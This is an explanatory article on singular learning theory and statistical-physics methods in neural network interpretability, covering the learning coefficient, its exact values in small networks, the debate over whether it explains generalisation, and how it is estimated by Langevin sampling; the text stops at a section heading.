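# Singular learning theory and other physics-inspired methods in neural network interpretability

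## Why would physics help explain a neural network?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, that deals with models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Since 2023 a group of AI safety researchers has applied the theory, along with older tools from statistical physics, to interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Physics is relevant because a gas and a network pose a similar problem. Each has far too many parts to follow one by one, but a few averages may still follow laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a network is in one respect easier to study, because an experimenter can record every parameter and every step of training. The difficulty is the complexity of the interactions.

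### What interpretability researchers look for

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The one-neuron network f(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b) has three: a, w and b. ReLU is an activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero; tanh and GELU are smooth alternatives. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is −log(1/2), about 0.69. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters.

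*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the units researchers use to describe what a trained network does. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as a direction in the space of activations that is active on text about the colour blue and, when strengthened, shifts the output towards blue things. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text). Given the sequence A B C A B, the two heads together locate the earlier A B and predict C. To find out whether a component matters, researchers perform an ablation, which means they remove or replace its output and see how much the model's behaviour changes. If the model stops predicting C without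 the second head, the prediction depended on that head.

Single neurons are often poor units of analysis, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features. It learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. One of these might respond to Python code that reads and writes files. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several concepts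 even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### The posterior as a Boltzmann distribution

Statistical physics assigns probabilities to states according to their energy. A system at temperature T is in state x with probability

P(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z,

where E(x) is the energy and Z, the partition function, is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann distribution. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, works out its two extremes. At very high temperature all states become equally likely. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability gathers on the states of lowest energy and spreads evenly among them if there are several.

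Bayesian statistics reaches the same formula by another road. A Bayesian learner does not pick one best parameter setting w. It begins with a prior φ(w), a distribution over settings, and reweights each setting by the probability that it gives to the data. Let L(w) be the average loss over n samples, with the loss on each sample equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Probabilities of independent samples multiply, so the whole dataset has probability exp(−nL(w)). The posterior, the learner's distribution after seeing the data, is then

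p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−nβL(w)) / Z.

Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference; larger values give the data more weight, and smaller values give it less. Loss plays the role of energy and nβ is one over the temperature, so adding data has the effect of cooling. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (1996) already gave the posterior a temperature of 1/n. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, extended this observation to a full dictionary, which in learning terms is roughly as follows.

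| Statistical physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| State | Parameter setting w |
| Energy | Loss L(w) |
| Inverse temperature | Sample size times β |
| Density of states | Prior φ(w) |
| Partition function | Total weight of all settings, the "evidence" |
| Entropy of a region | Logarithm of the volume of parameters in it |
| Free energy of a region | Minus the logarithm of the region's total weight |
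| Phase transition | The posterior moves from one kind of solution to another |

(Physicists also divide the free energy by the inverse temperature, a convention that singular learning theory usually drops.)

Free energy is the most useful entry. Suppose a landscape contains two flat-bottomed basins. The narrow one has a lower loss, by 0.01 per sample, and the broad one has a thousand times the volume. With β = 1 and a uniform prior, the broad basin outweighs the narrow one by a factor of 1000·exp(−0.01n) after n samples. The broad basin holds 87 per cent of the posterior after 500 samples, about half after 690, and 11 per cent after 900. The broad, slightly worse solution dominates until there is enough data for the narrow basin's lower loss to outweigh its smaller volume. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents this trade-off between loss and volume as the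 central idea of the theory, and the switch between basins as a first-order phase transition, like freezing.

The changeover in the two-basin example is continuous and takes several hundred samples. Hohm points out that a finite system with a smooth energy function has a smooth free energy, so true phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely many parts. The freezing of a bucket of water looks like a jump because the bucket holds about 10²⁵ molecules.

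Other results borrowed from physics don't require taking a limit. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (Plummer, 2026) proves that when β changes, the posterior average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the log-likelihood of the data. The identity holds at every sample size and for every model in which the averages exist. An experimenter can therefore estimate how an average would respond to a small change in β by measuring fluctuations while β is held fixed.

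### Flat directions

The classical theory of large samples assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the best parameter setting. Two matrices describe the bowl. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each principal direction. For the loss a² + b², the curvature is 2 in every direction. The Fisher information measures how fast the model's predictions change, to second order, as the parameters move. For a logarithmic loss like the one above, averaged over unlimited data, the two matrices are equal wherever the model matches the true distribution exactly.

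About the smallest deep network there is has the form f(x) = abx. If the right answer is always zero and inputs have typical size one, the loss, measured as average squared error, is a²b². It is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross in the plane of a and b. At the point a = 0, b = 3, the loss has curvature 18 in the direction of a and none in the direction of b, and b can change by any amount without changing the loss. At the centre of the cross the curvature is zero in every direction, but the loss still rises as the fourth power of the distance if a and b grow together. This freedom to change parameters with little or no change in the loss is called degeneracy. A singularity is a best setting near which the loss can't be approximated by a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Every point of the cross is a singularity, and the approximation is worst at the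 centre.

Real networks have a great deal of this freedom. Hoogland gives the example of a dead ReLU neuron, one whose input is negative on all the data. It always outputs zero, so the weight that multiplies its output can take any value. Plummer lists products of matrices, which generalize the product ab, where one factor can grow while the other shrinks to compensate. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, but a swap alone only gives a second copy of the solution elsewhere in the landscape, with no continuous path of solutions to move along.

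Degeneracy matters because it changes how much each parameter adds to a model's expected loss on new data. LaMont and Wiggins show that in a regular model, where the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, each parameter adds 1/(2n), where n is the number of training examples, regardless of what the model is. They compare this to the equipartition theorem of physics, by which every degree of freedom of a simple system carries the same thermal energy. Hoogland points out that, by this rule, a network with a billion parameters should generalise badly, but in practice it generalises well. In a singular model, the parameter count can be replaced by a smaller number, twice the learning coefficient λ, which is the exponent at which the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted loss goes to zero.

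### A small test case

Many experiments in the field use one toy problem, modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Experimenters train the network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network soon memorises the training pairs, but its accuracy on the others stays near chance for a long time before improving sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

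Modular addition is a useful test problem because researchers already know how some networks solve it. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who analysed the insides of grokked networks found an algorithm built on trigonometric identities. Measures derived from that algorithm rose steadily during the long plateau in the test score, and the score improved suddenly as the network completed the circuit and then shed its memorised answers. The task therefore has two competing solutions that both fit the training data, memorisation and the trigonometric algorithm, and researchers can check new methods against the known circuit. However, training a language model differs greatly in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the pressure towards small weights, and no study has extended the quantitative conclusions to large-scale pretraining.

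### How the field came about

Physicists began studying neural networks in the 1980s. Simon and colleagues trace this work to papers by Hopfield in 1982, Amit and co-workers in 1985 and Gardner in 1988. In Hopfield's network, two-state neurons settle into a local minimum of an energy function. Hohm shows that physicists had already written down the same function for spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, came from statistics and algebraic geometry instead.

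Singular learning theory reached AI safety at a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 2023. The agenda that followed, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed to understand a finished network through the sequence of phase transitions that built it, much as embryologists understand a body through its development. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had established the research programme. In October 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, a research group devoted to it, with a grant of $142,000. In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and others from Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent that treats singular learning theory as one of several theoretical bets. Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million,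 of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

### The hope and the doubt

Circuit research currently depends on a good guess about what a model contains. For example, researchers suspect that a model has induction heads, write a score that detects them, and then look for them. Similarly, researchers needed to know the finished algorithm before they could define the measures that tracked grokking. The geometry of the loss landscape may reflect the algorithm a network has learned, a hypothesis that Hoogland calls structural Bayesianism. If it does, measuring the geometry could reveal a circuit that nobody had thought to look for, and calculating free energies could predict which of several possible circuits a given dataset will produce. Hoogland compares AI today to steam engines around 1817, when engineers improved boilers by tinkering, boilers exploded, and thermodynamics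 was still decades away.

Supporters of the programme acknowledge that its weakest point is the gap between Bayesian theory and how large networks are trained. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which moves one set of parameters downhill in small noisy steps, whereas a Bayesian posterior describes a whole population of settings. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* concedes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, which is what a single training run amounts to. It also lists ways the agenda could fail even if that gap closes. Most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that sorting them saves no work. Replying to a question under the announcement of Timaeus, Murfet distinguished two meanings of "phase transition". In a Bayesian transition, the posterior shifts as the sample size grows. In a dynamical one,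 a training run lingers under the influence of one critical point of the loss and then moves to another, which leaves a step in the loss curve. He argued that, with enough data, a Bayesian transition should underlie a dynamical one if the later solution has the higher learning coefficient. He also said it was not yet established that Bayesian transitions exist in networks beyond toy size.

The theorems about λ, however, hold as the sample size goes to infinity. When Timaeus began its work in late 2023, its main uncertainties included whether the theory's quantities could be estimated at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. Late in 2026, Barez and colleagues still judged the evidence from estimated learning coefficients to be largely retrospective. Researchers had matched changes in the estimate to known events in training but had not yet predicted a transition.

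A theorem about a limit that real networks never reach can still be useful. Simon and colleagues describe a rule that theorists derived for infinitely wide networks, which sets the learning rate (the size of each training step). Engineers use it to tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, and the method works at widths where the asymptotic argument does not fully explain its success. How well it works depends on how quickly the best learning rate converges as networks get wider, which can be measured. The corresponding question for singular learning theory is how much data it takes before the exact geometry of a singularity begins to govern what a network does.

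## How does singular learning theory measure complexity?

Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a solution by how much room there is around it for settings that do almost as well. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest loss the model can reach, and let V(ε) be the volume of all settings for which K(w) is below a small tolerance ε. As the tolerance goes to zero, the volume shrinks according to the law

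V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity (a whole number, at least 1) and c is a constant. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to a small ball around one trained setting, where the exponent is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). If several regions reach the same lowest loss, the one with the smallest λ contains nearly all the volume at small ε, so the coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the local ones.

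Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. If λ is 3, halving the error tolerance cuts the volume to an eighth. Specifying that smaller region takes three more bits, because each bit halves the volume.

### Four small landscapes

The law is easiest to see in cases with one or two parameters, each confined between −1 and 1.

| K | Length or area where K < ε | λ | m |
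|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | about 4·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 4·ε^(1/2)·(1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

The first row is the ordinary bowl, which in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so 2λ is its parameter count. The quartic w⁴ in the second row has a much flatter bottom. At a tolerance of one in a hundred million, its interval of low-loss settings is a hundred times as long as that of w², and 2λ is only half a parameter. The third row has two parameters, but the loss depends only on their sum. The low-loss settings therefore form a strip along the line u = −v, and λ is the same as for a single parameter.

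The last row is the cross from the two-weight network f(x) = abx. Its low-loss settings satisfy |uv| < √ε and fill four arms that taper away from the centre. Adding up the width along the arms gives the logarithm in the table. The cross covers an area of about 0.032 at ε = 10⁻⁶, which is eight times the area of the strip, and at ε = 10⁻¹² it covers fifteen times the area of the strip. The two shapes have the same exponent, and m accounts for the slowly growing ratio between their areas.

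A simpler measure would be to subtract the number of flat directions from the number of parameters. Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* shows where this works and where it fails. It works for (u+v)², which has two parameters and one flat direction, leaving one effective parameter. For w⁴ the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the count gives no effective parameters, even though w affects the loss. The count is also zero at the centre of the cross, whether flat directions are identified by zero curvature or by lines along which the loss is exactly constant. But λ there is 1/2, as it is everywhere else on the cross, since the second line raises m without changing λ.

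### From volume to free energy

The volume law matters because it determines how much posterior weight a region has after n samples. A setting that is worse than the best by K(w) per sample loses a factor of about exp(−nK(w)) in weight. That factor is close to one while K is well below 1/n and negligible once K is well above it. The total weight is therefore roughly the volume at tolerance 1/n, which the law puts at c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm, and restoring the loss L of the best setting, gives Watanabe's expansion of the free energy:

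F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, and the expansion becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n. The remainder includes the constant c and the broad basin's thousandfold advantage in volume from the earlier two-basin example. That advantage contributes log 1000, or about 6.9, at every sample size, whereas the λ term keeps growing with n.

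The same expansion gives the expected error on new data. The free energy is the total loss a Bayesian learner accumulates while predicting the samples one at a time, so the expected loss on the next sample is the increase in F when n increases by one, which is about L + λ/n. A model with a million parameters and a λ of 2,500 would generalise about as well as a regular model with 5,000 parameters.

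Watanabe's proof assumes that K is analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own power series. It also assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, the parameter space is bounded and closed, and the prior is positive at the best settings. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, adds a condition called relatively finite variance: as a setting's average performance approaches that of the best settings, its sample-to-sample differences from them must shrink at least as fast. The proof also keeps the number of parameters fixed while n goes to infinity. Training a larger network each time more data is collected does not approach this limit, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that for high-dimensional networks the error at finite n can be very large.

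Analyticity matters because a function that is only smooth may not have a positive λ. For example, exp(−1/w²), with value zero at w = 0, is smooth but not analytic there. It is below ε on an interval of length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. ReLU networks aren't analytic in their parameters either, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

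### What resolution of singularities does

The derivation above assumed the volume law. The law is easy to check for u²v² but far from obvious for a network's loss, where thousands of products and sums overlap. Watanabe's proof relies on the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964.

In polar coordinates, for example, the bowl u² + v² becomes r², a power of a single variable. The change also multiplies areas by a factor of r, because a thin ring far from the centre is larger than one close in. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that coordinate changes of this kind exist for every analytic K, however complicated its set of zeros. After the change, K is locally a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and the volume factor is a product of powers u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) and so on, up to factors that never vanish. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ),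 and m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum. For the bowl, h = 1 and k = 1 give λ = 1, which equals d/2 as expected. For u²v², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The theorem also explains why λ is always a rational number. It guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a given network is hard, and most of the mathematical work on learning coefficients has gone into that search.

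### When the simpler solution wins

In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters at every solution, so the log n term is the same for all of them. In a singular model, λ varies across parameter space, and each region has its own free energy. If two solutions have equal loss, the ratio of the lower-λ solution's posterior weight to the other's grows without limit as n increases. For example, if the two values of λ differ by 10, the ratio grows as n¹⁰.

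Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower per sample than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher. After n samples, the better fit raises the log of its posterior weight relative to the simple solution by 0.01n, and the higher λ reduces it by 10 log n. At 1,000 samples the gain is 10 and the penalty is 69, so nearly all the posterior weight is on the simple solution. The two terms balance when n = 1000 log n, at about 9,100 samples. At 20,000 samples the gain is 200 and the penalty is 99, so nearly all the weight is on the complex solution.

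The simple solution's share of the weight falls from 90 to 10 per cent within about 500 samples, which is quick compared with the estimated 9,100 samples it takes to reach the crossover. That estimate ignores the bounded remainder, which includes the constants c. If these differed by a factor of a thousand, the crossover would move by about 800 samples either way. With a λ difference of 1 instead of 10, the same constants would matter far more, since the competing term would be only log n.

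### Networks whose coefficients are known

Linear networks, which multiply matrices and have no activation function, are the best understood. With two matrices, the model is reduced-rank regression. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recounts that Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out its λ in 2005 for every combination of layer sizes and every rank of the true matrix. Aoyagi later extended the result to any depth. The table gives values from her formula for networks with 100 neurons in every layer and no biases, when the correct output is always zero.

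| Weight matrices | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 |

Beyond 100 matrices, λ stops falling. If the true matrix instead has full rank, λ is 5,000 at every depth. So λ depends on the true matrix as well as on the architecture. This is a problem for statisticians who want to choose a rank by comparing free energies, because, as Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer point out in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013), they need λ to do so, and λ depends on the true rank. It isn't a problem in tests, where the experimenter can choose the true matrix. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) computed exact coefficients for random linear networks with between 2 and 800 hidden layers.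 Researchers use such values to check estimates obtained by sampling.

A linear network computes only a linear function, however deep it is. Most of the results for networks with a nonlinear activation function cover only one hidden layer. Aoyagi's 2025 paper treats ReLU by splitting the inputs into regions where each neuron is either always on or always off. The network is linear within each region, and λ is a sum of the values for the corresponding linear networks. A neuron that is off for all inputs drops out of the calculation.

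*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for many smooth activation functions, including tanh and swish, and explains the formula as a shopping problem. Consider a tanh network with one input, one output and 128 hidden neurons, whose correct output is always zero. The shopper has a budget of 128 (the number of input weights) and can buy up to 128 items (the number of output weights). The shop has one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which are the powers of x in the Taylor series of tanh. Buying the cheapest items first, the shopper gets eleven for 121 and spends the remaining 7 on part of an item priced at 23. The total is about 11.3 items, and λ is half of that, about 5.65.

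In this one-input case, Kurumadani's formula agrees with an exact value Aoyagi found earlier. The network has 256 parameters, so a regular model of its size would have a λ of 128. At a typical setting that outputs zero, where the output weights are all zero and the input weights all differ, λ is 64. The figure of 5.65 is for the most singular setting, where all the weights are zero. Widening the network to 512 neurons only doubles that figure.

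With several inputs, the bound can be too high. For a network of two d × d matrices with no activation function, the bound is d²/2, but the true value is 3d²/8 when d is even. Kurumadani's sufficient conditions also assume continuous inputs. He notes that discrete inputs need separate treatment, and the tokens that language models read are discrete.

Not every kind of singularity lowers λ. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studied networks whose activation function is a power, such as squaring. The functions that such a network can compute form a curved set, which can have singular points of its own, for instance where two sheets of it cross. Graziani proved that, outside the degenerate cases where the architecture has redundant parts, λ usually stays at d/2 at these points, where d is the number of parameters minus the number of continuous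 symmetries. This holds as long as the function responds to changes in all d remaining directions. If at some setting it responds to only r of them, λ is at most (d+r)/4.

The one-neuron network f(x) = b·(ax)² shows the reverse situation. Its functions form a straight line, which has no singular points. Yet λ is 1/4 at the zero function and 1/2 everywhere else, because the output barely changes with a when a is near zero. λ therefore depends on how the parameters map onto functions, not only on the shape of the set of functions.

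General methods for computing λ exactly still work only for tiny models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds λ for any polynomial loss in two parameters. It also notes that researchers who estimate λ for parts of transformers have no exact values to check their estimates against.

### Does λ explain why networks generalise?

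Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023) argued that none of this explains why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 correctly labelled images, and often the same images with random labels. Many functions fit the training data but fail on new data, yet training tends to find one that works on both. Skalse attributed this to a bias towards simple functions. Singular learning theory shows that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, but this explains good generalisation only if low λ goes with simple functions, which the theorems don't guarantee.

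Skalse's example was a learning machine with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree up to four. Its five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five separate parameters. The constant 1 and x⁴ fit a single data point, (1, 1), equally well. Skalse arranged the products so that x⁴ has more directions of freedom around it than the constant, and concluded that x⁴ has the lower λ. The machine would then favour x⁴ even though the constant is simpler.

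Counting directions is misleading here for the same reason as at the centre of the cross. Aoyagi proved that when a loss is a sum of squares in separate sets of parameters, the λs of those squares add up. Each of the five polynomial coefficients contributes 1/2, whether its target is zero or one. If inputs range over an interval, λ is therefore 5/2 for all five monomials, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients. Only m differs, from 7 for the constant to 11 for x⁴. The posterior still favours x⁴, but only because of the log log n term.

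A small change to the example repairs Skalse's argument. Suppose a model computes f(x) = a³ + bx². If the true function is the constant 1, the loss near the solution is quadratic in a and b, and λ is 1. If the true function is x², the loss grows as a⁶ in one direction, and λ is 1/6 + 1/2, or 2/3. The more complicated function has the lower λ, so Skalse was right that a low λ need not mean a simple function.

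In a reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise, when classical formulas would penalise it for every parameter. He thought the theory came close to answering this, though he had doubts about the infinite-data limit, relatively finite variance, and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about. Murfet wrote that existing results were "far from resolving" this question, and that he had met people at the Berkeley conference who believed otherwise. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

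They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes to the second question. Murfet argued that it at least makes the question precise. The error of a typical parameter setting drawn from the posterior is about L + (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, so the question becomes why networks trained on natural data have low L, λ and ν. Skalse accepted this reduction but expected more from directly studying the map from parameters to functions.

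Skalse had also claimed that the theory ignores both that map and the prior. Patrick Foré, quoted in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. Foré is right about the map, since the polynomial example works by changing it. But Skalse is closer to right about the prior, because Aoyagi's paper includes a short proof that λ is the same for every prior that is positive at the solution. Two such priors can therefore favour very different functions and still have the same λ.

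One participant sketched how low λ could go with simplicity in actual networks. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a model with four has a spare neuron, which creates flat directions. Kurumadani's formula gives exact values consistent with this. For tanh networks with one input and one output, a four-neuron model has a λ of 3.25 when the truth needs three neurons and 4 when it needs all four. Skalse objected that this only helps if small networks describe the world well. The participant agreed that this was an assumption about the world. No theorem about λ can supply it. Carroll, also replying, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse said he believed that too, but complained that the explanation then rests on this belief rather than on the mathematics.

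Skalse also objected to relying on the limit of unlimited data, where classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner which minimises its training error will generalise, provided its VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) is finite. Foré answered that λ/n describes the average case, while the classical guarantee covers the worst case. λ/n is therefore more informative, but it is still asymptotic, and Skalse's puzzle was about small training sets. Murfet thought the usefulness of the asymptotic formula was an empirical question. He reported that it had worked surprisingly well at modest n in a toy network and left the question open for language models.

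Skalse also doubted that crossings such as the centre of the cross would dominate the posterior in practice. For the loss u²v², the central square with a tenth of the full width takes up 1 per cent of the area but contains 42 per cent of the settings with loss below ε = 10⁻⁶, and 69 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹². The share approaches 100 per cent as ε shrinks, which the theory requires, but it does so very slowly because it depends on a ratio of logarithms.

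Another participant raised a similar objection to Skalse's own explanation, which was that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complex ones. They said that the general argument for this gives only an upper limit on the share of the space that complex functions occupy, and that it applies to any simply described map, including polynomial fits that generalise badly. The argument does not explain why the simple functions that turn out to be useful occupy so much of a neural network's parameter space.

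By the end of the exchange, Murfet's case for the theory had shifted from generalisation to understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training. Skalse agreed that the theory might well help there.

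## How is the learning coefficient estimated in a large network?

When a network is too complex for an exact formula, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They randomly perturb the trained parameters, favoring settings with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise indicates a lower λ.

### The estimator

The estimator starts from the λ log n term in the free energy, which becomes λ log t at a general inverse temperature t = nβ. The slope of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature is the average energy, which here is the average amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The slope of λ log t is λ/t. Multiplying the average excess loss by t therefore gives back λ, and this is what Lau and colleagues compute:

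λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*)).

Here w* is the trained setting, and the draws w come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent gives the posterior at the chosen temperature. The second term pulls the draws back towards w*, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly. This second term replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC.

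Watanabe proved that when β = 1/log n, the average of λ̂ approaches λ as n grows, provided the draws stay within a bounded region around a true minimum. The tether does not strictly confine the draws to such a region, so experiments that use it fall outside the theorem, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*.

### Drawing the samples

The usual way to produce the draws is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

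Δw = −(η/2)·[nβ·g(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where η is the step size, g(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and the noise has variance η in every coordinate. Without the noise, the chain of settings would settle at the bottom of the basin. A full estimate goes as follows.

1. Start the chain at w* and measure the loss there.
2. Take a random minibatch, compute its loss and gradient at the current setting, and record the loss.
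3. Update the parameters, then repeat from step 2 for hundreds or thousands of steps.
4. Discard the burn-in, the early stretch in which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ. Running several chains with different noise shows how much the answer varies.

Step size matters most in practice. If it is too small, the chain doesn't have time to spread out and λ̂ comes out too low. Steps that are too large make the chain unstable, so λ̂ comes out too high or the computation fails. Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with a diagnostic from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects steps with too much numerical error. They compute how often MALA would have accepted the chain's steps and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. Their appendix advises a larger step when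 acceptance falls below that range, but this looks like a slip, since larger steps increase the error. They also inspect the recorded losses, because even a slow upward slope after burn-in can mean that λ̂ is far too low.

No formula gives the right settings for a new network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which is to try a grid of values for step size, nβ and γ on several training checkpoints and, if nothing works, to lengthen the chains or enlarge the batches. The resulting settings can differ greatly between networks. The table compares the settings for Lau and colleagues' largest test on deep linear networks with those for a language model in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). The language model is from Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints.

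| Setting | Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| γ | 1 | 300 |
| nβ/γ | about 72,000 | 0.1 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 |

Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains for each estimate, which took about three and a half hours on one H200 graphics processor. They found the theoretical temperature unusable for these models because it made the estimates unstable.

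### Which directions the estimate counts

The ratio nβ/γ matters because it decides which directions in parameter space the estimate can detect. This is easiest to see for a bowl. Along a direction with curvature μ, the loss is ½μu², where u is the distance from w*. The draws then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). Averaging the loss over them, multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

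λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ), with τ = nβ and r² = 1/γ.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use this formula in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, and note that it is half of what David MacKay (1992) called the effective number of well-determined parameters. A bowl with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 is curved in all three directions, so its exact λ is 1.5.

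| τr² | Share from μ = 100 | Share from μ = 1 | Share from μ = 0.01 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to λ̂ only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ. That threshold was about 0.000014 in the deep linear test and 10 in the Pythia estimates. Curvatures in two different networks aren't directly comparable, but the thresholds are so far apart that success in the deep linear test is weak evidence that the Pythia estimates are accurate. If all the curvatures are far below the threshold, λ̂ is proportional to their sum and no longer reflects the number of curved directions, so doubling τr² doubles the estimate.

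The formula requires only the Hessian or the Fisher information, not singularity theory, so a change in λ̂ could reflect ordinary curvature. Ji and colleagues separate the effects of curvature from those of singularity by evaluating both the true loss and its quadratic approximation on the same draws.

At a singularity the estimate approaches λ even more slowly. Cai (2026) calculates in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that for the cross u²v², whose λ is 1/2, an ideal sampler with a loose tether would return 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. The shortfall shrinks only as one over a logarithm, so by Cai's formula, halving it would take an nβ more than a million times as large.

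Temperature also determines how much the draws differ from the trained network in behaviour. By definition, the average rise in loss is λ̂/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues report estimates on the order of hundreds for Pythia. At nβ = 30, a λ̂ of 100 means an average rise of 3.3 per token, or a 28-fold drop in the probability of the correct next token. Ji and colleagues likewise found that, under standard settings, the draws leave the region where the model keeps its predictions.

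### One component, or one kind of data

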